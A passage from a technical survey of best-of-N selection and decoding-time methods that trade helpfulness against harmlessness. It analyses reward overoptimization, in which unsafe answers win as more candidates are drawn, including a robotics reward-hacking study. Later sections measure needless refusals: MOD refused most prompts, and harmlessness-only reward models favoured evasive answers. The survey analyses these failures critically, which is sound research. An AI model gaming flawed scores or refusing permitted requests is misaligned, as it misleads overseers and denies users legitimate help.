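$$\max\left\{\frac{\tilde r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta},\ 0\right\},$$

where $\lambda$ is set so that these weights average 1. A larger $\beta$ spreads the choice over more answers.

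Let $\kappa$ be the unsafe share of the answers that pass, and let $C$ be the average squared weight. Then

$$P(\text{unsafe}) \le \kappa + \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}, \qquad C-1 \le \frac{\text{range of } \tilde r}{\beta}.$$

The limit doesn't depend on $N$, but it can be loose. In the simulation, $\kappa$ was 2.5%, the range was 4 and $\beta$ was 1, so the guarantee allows up to 34% unsafe answers. The actual share stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every sample size. With $\beta = 0.02$, the method behaved more like best-of-N, and the unsafe share reached 15% at 8,192 candidates.

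In the language-model experiment with Beaver, the method kept the unsafe share closer to that of a random passing answer than best-of-N did. With Skywork, the unsafe share was 8.7% for the method and 6.8% for best-of-N. Skywork tended to rank safe answers first, so following its scores less closely meant choosing unsafe answers more often. The method also can't remove unsafe answers that have already passed the filter.

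Huang and colleagues' approach may also give up too much quality. Yu and colleagues call it overly conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers alike, including good ones. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that earlier methods of this kind are suboptimal when the goal is to win pairwise comparisons rather than earn a high average reward. They find that best-of-N is still open to overoptimization under that goal and propose a variant that provably avoids it. Their result concerns one reward model, so it doesn't address a contaminated filter.

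### Changing the mark, the filter or the number of samples

A stricter mark helps if the filter gives unsafe answers lower scores than safe ones. In the simulation, the filter scored safe passing answers 0.95 and unsafe ones 0.90, so raising the mark from 0.80 to 0.92 would have rejected all the unsafe answers. But if a stricter mark discards the same proportion of safe and unsafe answers at every level of helpfulness, it has the same effect as drawing fewer samples.

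Pandit and colleagues' comparison of cost models suggests that strictness alone may do little to make the answers that pass safer. The stricter model passed far fewer answers, but about 9% of the answers each model passed were unsafe. However, the comparison used two different models, not one model with two cutoffs.

A better filter lowers $\varepsilon$, the share of unsafe passing answers, which lowers the worst-case limit. But drawing more samples raises the limit again. If $\varepsilon$ falls to a tenth of its earlier value and the operator then draws ten times as many samples, the limit returns to about where it was.

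Drawing fewer samples gives a guarantee without any new method. With nine passing answers and $\kappa$ at 2.5%, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 20%, below the regularized method's guarantee of 34%. But small batches more often contain no passing answer, or only an unsafe one. With Skywork, a smaller batch would also have made the system less safe.

Yano and colleagues propose a way to decide, without labels, when to stop searching. Their program fits two normal distributions to the scores, treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stops before the estimated $N^*$ if the lower-mean distribution has a larger spread. This is a doubtful way to protect a harmlessness filter, because unsafe answers to a harmful request may have the higher mean helpfulness score, and the program would then treat them as correct.

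Changing the model that ranked the answers produced the largest improvement in the language-model experiment, halving the share of unsafe answers at 256 candidates. An operator can check for such a difference by running each helpfulness model on labelled harmful prompts with as many samples as the system will draw, since results with 16 candidates are a poor guide to results with 256.

### Do weighted sums and strict priority share the weakness?

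The language-model experiment tested only a pass mark, so applying its result to other rules is an inference. The mathematics carries over easily, because the lower bound above needs only two groups of answers and one score that ranks them. When every answer passes and the score is a weighted total, the same argument shows that unsafe answers eventually win if their totals have the heavier upper tail.

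The closest experiment is in robotics. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot policy propose up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time. A simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress on the task. The rule chose the sequence with the highest sum of the two scores, weighted equally. The researchers then deliberately added errors to the simulator, such as noise in the predicted positions of objects.

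An unsafe choice is "accepted" if the simulator predicts a violation but the task score outweighs it, and "missed" if the simulator predicts no violation. Only a rule that trades safety for progress can make accepted unsafe choices. Under the weighted sum, missed unsafe choices became more common with more candidates, rising from 17 to 50 with one type of error and from 16 to 42 with another. They also increased under a rule that first removed every action predicted to be unsafe, rising from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75 when positions were noisy.

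The two rules fail together because they pick the same action whenever the weighted sum picks one predicted to be safe. All such actions get the same safety score, so the weighted sum can only pick the one with the best task score, which the filter would also pick.

Across all 60 tasks and three types of error, however, going from 1 to 75 candidates lowered the share of runs with a violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator it fell to 4.5%, so the errors prevented most of the possible reduction. Drawing randomly among high-scoring actions reduced violations somewhat for all three types of error, but the best setting differed between them. Adjusting the weights helped in one group of tasks but made results worse under another type of error.

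Language-model scores are rarely tied in this way, and a smaller scoring error can then let a harmful answer win under a weighted sum than under a pass mark. Among the cleaning answers, A beats D on equal weights if the harmlessness model overrates A by more than two points, but it takes an error of four points for A to pass a mark of 6. Pandit and colleagues' rule, which penalizes only harm above a limit, also depends on the scores. When the scores contain errors, their upper bound on how far the selection can drift from what accurate scores would select grows with $N$, though the drift itself may not.

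In the same example, a lexicographic rule is less vulnerable to scoring errors. A would need a harmlessness score above 9 to beat E, an error of more than seven points. Ties are rare, so helpfulness seldom affects the choice. An unsafe answer generally has to outscore every safe answer on harmlessness to win, whereas with a pass mark it only has to reach the mark to remain a candidate.

Selecting on harmlessness alone means choosing the answer with the highest harmlessness score, even if that score is high by mistake. If the reward model's errors vary more on unsafe answers than on safe ones, a large enough batch will contain an unsafe answer that scores higher than any safe one. In Son and colleagues' comparison of selection rules, selecting on harmlessness alone did slightly worse with 16 samples than with 4, which hints at this effect, although the difference is within the sampling error.

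## How much helpfulness is given up for harmlessness in practice?

How much helpfulness is lost depends mostly on what people ask. An answer about removing a wine stain can easily be useful to the person asking and harmless to everyone else, but an answer to a request for help with fraud can hardly be both. Researchers mostly measure the trade-off on safety datasets, where harmful requests are common.

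### Why researchers expected a conflict

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, provided early quantitative evidence. Crowdworkers talked to a language model and compared two answers at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer. The researchers trained reward models on different mixtures of the two datasets, keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons. A reward model trained on only one dataset ranked pairs from the other much worse than chance.

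A real conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness would explain the result on the provocative prompts, because the more helpful answer to a question about robbing a bank is also the more harmful one. On ordinary tasks such as proofreading, both answers are usually harmless, so harmlessness gives no reason to prefer the less helpful one. The result there probably arose because the harmlessness model had learned to favour refusals and evasive answers, even where nothing called for them. The XSTest results fit this explanation, since Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only models nearly always failed on prompts that a model should answer.

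Bai and colleagues saw a similar problem in the assistants they trained. Early versions gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, for example by recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. A plain "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and probably enough for a high harmlessness score. Because the crowdworkers had picked the worse answer each time, the data showed little of what a good response to a harmful request looks like. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator" that would explain why a request was harmful and try to change the person's mind. A reward model trained on such data may score a curt refusal as highly as a careful one, in which case a selection rule that relies on it will not favor the careful one.

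The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was smaller in larger reward models. Giving the harmlessness data ten times as much weight in training lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. There was also little sign that training for harmlessness made answers to easy, ordinary prompts worse. Crowdworkers preferred the answers of the assistant trained for both qualities to those of hired human writers 56% of the time, compared with 51% for the assistant trained only for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues caution that this order didn't match their other rankings, probably because the writers' prompts differed from the usual ones.

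### Harmful requests and ordinary ones

A single correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness can hide large differences between prompts. If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, they favour different answers in a random pair with probability

$$\frac12 - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

In 53.83% of BeaverTails pairs, human annotators labeled one answer more helpful and the other more harmless, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.12 between helpfulness and harmlessness. If scores are normally distributed and there are 16 candidates, switching from helpfulness alone to equal weights would lower average helpfulness from 1.77 to 1.17 standard deviations above the mean and raise average harmlessness from 0.21 below the mean to 1.17 above it.

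Very different prompts could produce the same average, so a trade-off that seems mild overall could be larger on some of them. If the correlation were −0.6 on 55% of prompts and 0.5 on the rest, the labels would still disagree on about 54% of pairs. Equal weights would then lower helpfulness by 0.98 standard deviations on the first group of prompts and by 0.24 on the rest.

The mix of prompts matters even more in deployment. Suppose 1% of an assistant's prompts are harmful requests, and a selection rule lowers helpfulness on them by 5 points out of 10. The average over all prompts falls by only 0.05. If the rule also lowers helpfulness by half a point on each of the other prompts, the average falls by another 0.495. Needless caution can therefore reduce average helpfulness far more than refusing harmful requests does, and a test of only harmful requests can't measure that loss.

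### Best-of-N against fine-tuned models

Chittepu and colleagues compared selection with fine-tuning on 1,024 BeaverTails prompts. They started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that they had trained only to follow instructions, and ran best-of-20 with a weight on harm of 0, 0.6 and 2.0. They set the middle weight by calibrating it to a limit on average harm. They compared the results with those of two fine-tuning methods, Safe RLHF and SafeDPO, a simpler method that trains directly on comparisons. Two 7-billion-parameter Beaver models, one for helpfulness and one for harm, scored the answers.

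With no penalty for harm, best-of-20 returned very harmful answers. With a penalty of 0.6, its answers were more helpful than SafeDPO's and about as harmless. Raising the penalty to 2.0 made them less helpful and only slightly less harmful. Three methods that guide the model token by token produced answers that were less harmful than the unguided model's, but also less helpful. Safe RLHF had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers from 1 to 10, and its ratings also placed Safe RLHF first and best-of-20 roughly level with SafeDPO.

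Part of Safe RLHF's advantage probably comes from changing what the model writes. Best-of-20 can make an answer at most 20 times as likely as before, while fine-tuning has no such cap. In the earlier calibration, even a very large weight on the cost model's score lowered the average score of best-of-20 by only about one point. An operator who needs a larger reduction needs more candidates or a different model. With selection, however, the operator can change the limit on the average score with minutes of recalibration instead of another training run.

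### Why the evaluators disagreed about the price

The Beaver models' ratings changed clearly with the weight on harmlessness, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings were almost the same at weights of zero, 0.6 and 2.0. To explain the difference, Chittepu and colleagues calculated the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness ratings across all methods and weights. It was 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 for the Beaver models. They conclude that GPT-4o-mini tends to merge the two qualities into one judgement of how good an answer is. If so, a rule that gives up some helpfulness for harmlessness could leave both of its ratings almost unchanged. They therefore recommend the Beaver models for measuring the trade-off.

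The Beaver models' scores may also leave out differences a reader would notice and reflect others a reader wouldn't. The average score from the cost model used for selection fell by 0.63 when the weight on that score rose from zero to 0.6, which suggests a modest change. If the gap were the same on every prompt, the Bradley–Terry model implies that annotators would call the answer chosen at the higher weight less harmful about 65% of the time. A difference of that size might barely move a rating on a ten-point scale.

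A low correlation also doesn't prove that the Beaver models are accurate, because independent errors pull correlations towards zero. If each Beaver score had a correlation of 0.7 with the quality it should measure, a true correlation of 0.27 between the two qualities would appear as 0.13.

Human labels give some support to Chittepu and colleagues' finding. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.13 means that helpfulness and harmlessness favor different answers in about 46% of pairs, while a correlation of 0.73 means they do so in 24%. When people judged the two qualities separately for BeaverTails, their judgments favored different answers in 54% of pairs, much closer to the 46% for the Beaver models. This support is weak because the Beaver models learned from similar human labels.

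The correlations also pool very different methods. A method that produces broken sentences may get low ratings for both qualities, which raises the correlation even if fluent answers show a clear trade-off. The size of the trade-off also depends on how judges define helpfulness. A judge who thinks that instructions for fraud help nobody will rate a refusal as both more harmless and more helpful. This view is defensible, but it removes much of the trade-off by definition.

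GPT-4o-mini probably does mix the two qualities, then, but this doesn't show that people would notice the reduction in harm. A direct test would be to show people the answers chosen at zero and at 0.6 for the same prompts, without telling them which is which.

### How refusals raise safety scores

Karmakar and colleagues tested Swiss-Knife on 120 prompts drawn equally from Anthropic's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests truthfulness. They ran each method on every prompt at seven settings of the weights, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

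Two of the competing methods combine models that have each been fine-tuned for one objective. Rewarded Soups averages the models' parameters. Multi-objective decoding, or MOD, mixes their predictions instead. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, derive its rule, which picks the next token $z$ with the highest value of

$$\prod_i \pi_i(z \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_i},$$

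where $\pi_i$ is the model fine-tuned for objective $i$ and $w_i$ is the user's weight. The table gives the averages over all seven settings:

| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 |
| Plain model | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 |
| Best-of-7 | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 |
| MOD | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 |

MOD has the highest safety score, but it refused 66.6% of the prompts, compared with 29.9% for the plain model and 27.5% for Swiss-Knife. The safety score measures only the absence of toxic and harmful content, so a refusal scores almost perfectly even when the prompt is harmless.

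The effect of refusals can be removed from the safety scores. If a share $f$ of the responses are refusals that score 1, and the remaining answers average $s$, the overall safety score is $f + (1-f)s$. Solving for $s$ gives 0.973 for MOD, 0.964 for the plain model and 0.950 for Swiss-Knife. MOD's lead over the plain model shrinks from 0.016 to 0.009. Even this comparison may favour MOD, because the questions a model answers may be safer on average if it refuses more often.

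Many of MOD's refusals must have been needless. Only a third of the prompts came from the harmlessness data, so at least half of its refusals were to prompts from the other two sets, where most questions presumably deserved an answer. We can't tell in the same way whether the plain model or Swiss-Knife refused needlessly, because both refused fewer than a third of the prompts.

This result may not be typical of MOD, however. With all the weight on helpfulness, MOD and Rewarded Soups both reduce to the helpfulness model alone. Yet at that setting, Rewarded Soups scored 0.714 for quality and 0.910 for safety, while MOD scored 0.363 and 0.992. If both used the same fine-tuned models, at least one method probably wasn't working as designed.

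### A higher score and a narrow range

Compared with the plain model, Swiss-Knife gained 0.104 in quality and lost 0.011 in safety. However, Swiss-Knife selects among continuations from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained to follow instructions, while the plain model is the separate 7-billion-parameter model on which the scorers are built. The comparison didn't include the Qwen model on its own, so some or all of the gain in quality may come from that model and not from the selection.

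The judge adds uncertainty. When it scored identical answers twice in a separate test, its harmfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.984, but its helpfulness ratings had a correlation of only 0.268 and changed by 0.167 on average. Averaging over 840 answers removes most of this random variation, but it doesn't remove any consistent preference for one model's style.

Changing the weights barely changed the results. Moving all the weight from helpfulness to harmlessness left Swiss-Knife's quality at 0.799 and raised its safety from 0.955 to 0.973. The plain model doesn't use the weights, so differences between its seven runs show how much the scores vary by chance. Its safety ranged from 0.968 to 0.981 and its quality from 0.668 to 0.717. Swiss-Knife's safety varied only slightly more than the plain model's, and its quality varied less.

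Swiss-Knife lost no measurable quality when the weights changed, but it also gained little harmlessness, so this result doesn't show that a model can become more harmless without becoming less helpful. Karmakar and colleagues point out that their evenly spaced results cover only a small region.

### Mixing and guiding models

MOD looks much better in its creators' tests. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Alpaca-7B on BeaverTails comparisons, one using judgments of which answer was better and the other using judgments of which was safer. They then mixed the two copies' predictions at eleven settings. The curve of helpfulness against harmlessness generally lay above that of Rewarded Soups and slightly below that of a method that retrains the model for every setting.

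One example shows how a mixture can avoid the trade-off. The question is how best to keep someone quiet. The model tuned for helpfulness suggests gagging the person, while the one tuned for safety briefly suggests a few ways to distract them. An equal mixture of the two gives detailed suggestions, such as a colouring book for a child or a walk for an adult. The question has an innocent reading, so a more detailed answer doesn't have to be more dangerous.

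Shi and colleagues also gave harmlessness a negative weight, which steers the model towards harmful answers. The weights on the two qualities always add up to 1:

| Weight on harmlessness | Harmlessness score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.26 | 7.28 |
| −1 | −11.96 | 7.45 |
| −2 | −13.47 | 8.59 |
| −3 | −13.78 | 8.68 |
| −4 | −14.88 | 7.49 |

The first step below zero raises helpfulness by 0.17 points and lowers harmlessness by 3.70. The last step lowers both, so beyond some point tolerating more harm no longer makes the answers more helpful.

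PARM, Lin and colleagues' guidance system, reached a hypervolume of 113.4 with Alpaca-7B on about 1,500 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Guidance with a separate reward model for each quality reached 99.3, MOD 90.0 and Rewarded Soups 69.8. When a user asked how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught, PARM listed methods if all the weight was on helpfulness and refused if it was all on harmlessness. With equal weights, it advised the user to make sure every claim was accurate and to seek legal advice, which is harmless and sounds helpful but isn't what the user asked for.

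Lin and colleagues also used PARM's 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca. Hypervolume rose to 121.7. If the reference point was the same, using a model nine times larger raised it by only about 7%. Hypervolume doesn't measure how much helpfulness was lost for each gain in harmlessness. Their other measure, the sum of each average reward multiplied by its weight, rises whenever the rewards rise, so a high value doesn't prove that the weights control the answers.

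MAVIS, by Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), trains a small value model for each objective and combines the models' predictions using the user's weights. They report better trade-offs than from combining separately fine-tuned models or training one value model that takes the weights as an input. Like PARM and MOD, MAVIS changes the probabilities the text is sampled from, so it can produce answers that would rarely appear among 16 or 20 ordinary samples. This makes its results only indirect evidence about choosing among complete answers.

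### The first gains are cheap and the last are expensive

The clearest numbers on the shape of the trade-off come from Rewarded Soups in the Swiss-Knife comparison:

| Weights for Rewarded Soups | Quality | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.714 | 0.910 |
| Half helpfulness, half harmlessness | 0.675 | 0.993 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.408 | 0.998 |

Nearly all the safety gain came from moving the first half of the weight to harmlessness, which raised safety by 0.083 and lowered quality by 0.039, a loss no larger than the chance variation in the plain model's runs. Moving the other half raised safety by only another 0.005 and lowered quality by another 0.267.

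Chittepu and colleagues' experiments with best-of-20 show a similar pattern. As the limit on harm approached the lowest level that selection could reach, the helpfulness given up for each further reduction in harm rose steeply. At the other extreme, with negative weights in MOD, a large increase in harm brings little extra helpfulness. An operator therefore gains most by avoiding both extremes.

These results do not independently confirm one another, because most of the prompts come from BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF or Anthropic's data, and the scores often come from the Beaver models or similar reward models. A higher score from such a model does not by itself show that people would prefer a method's answers. The Swiss-Knife results rely on a single language-model judge instead of those reward models.

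Model size also limits what we can conclude. Most of the experiments use models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and even the 65-billion-parameter Alpaca is an early model, far behind the systems people use in 2026. A stronger model may find a safe and useful answer where a weaker one only complies or refuses, which would reduce the trade-off. But it could also help more effectively with a harmful request, making each mistake more serious. We can't tell from these experiments which effect is larger.

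### The task, the candidates and the scorers

Some of the trade-off is inherent in the task, so more samples or better reward models can't remove it. For example, if a person wants to commit fraud and asks for a method that works, an answer that satisfies the request makes the fraud easier.

Helpfulness can be lost when a good answer exists but the language model rarely writes it. For example, a detailed warning about mixing cleaning products could be both helpful and harmless, but a selection rule can return it only if it is in the batch. Safe RLHF's better results suggest that this was part of the problem for best-of-20.

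Helpfulness is lost when the scorers penalize an answer for harm that isn't there, as the harmlessness-only models do on ordinary prompts. The rule that combines the scores can also give up harmlessness without gaining any helpfulness. On 125 harmlessness prompts, Karmakar and colleagues compared two versions of their tournament that chose from the same candidates. The version that accounted for uncertainty and used the scorers again in its final choice had a judged toxicity of 0.047, compared with 0.089 for the other, and its response quality was 0.008 higher.

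An operator can find out why a system gives up helpfulness for harmlessness by having people judge every candidate answer for a sample of prompts. If the candidates include an answer that people find both helpful and harmless, but the system returns a worse one, the problem is in the reward models or the selection rule. If no candidate is both but a person can write an answer that is, the operator needs more candidates per prompt or a better language model. If nobody can write one, the conflict comes from the request.
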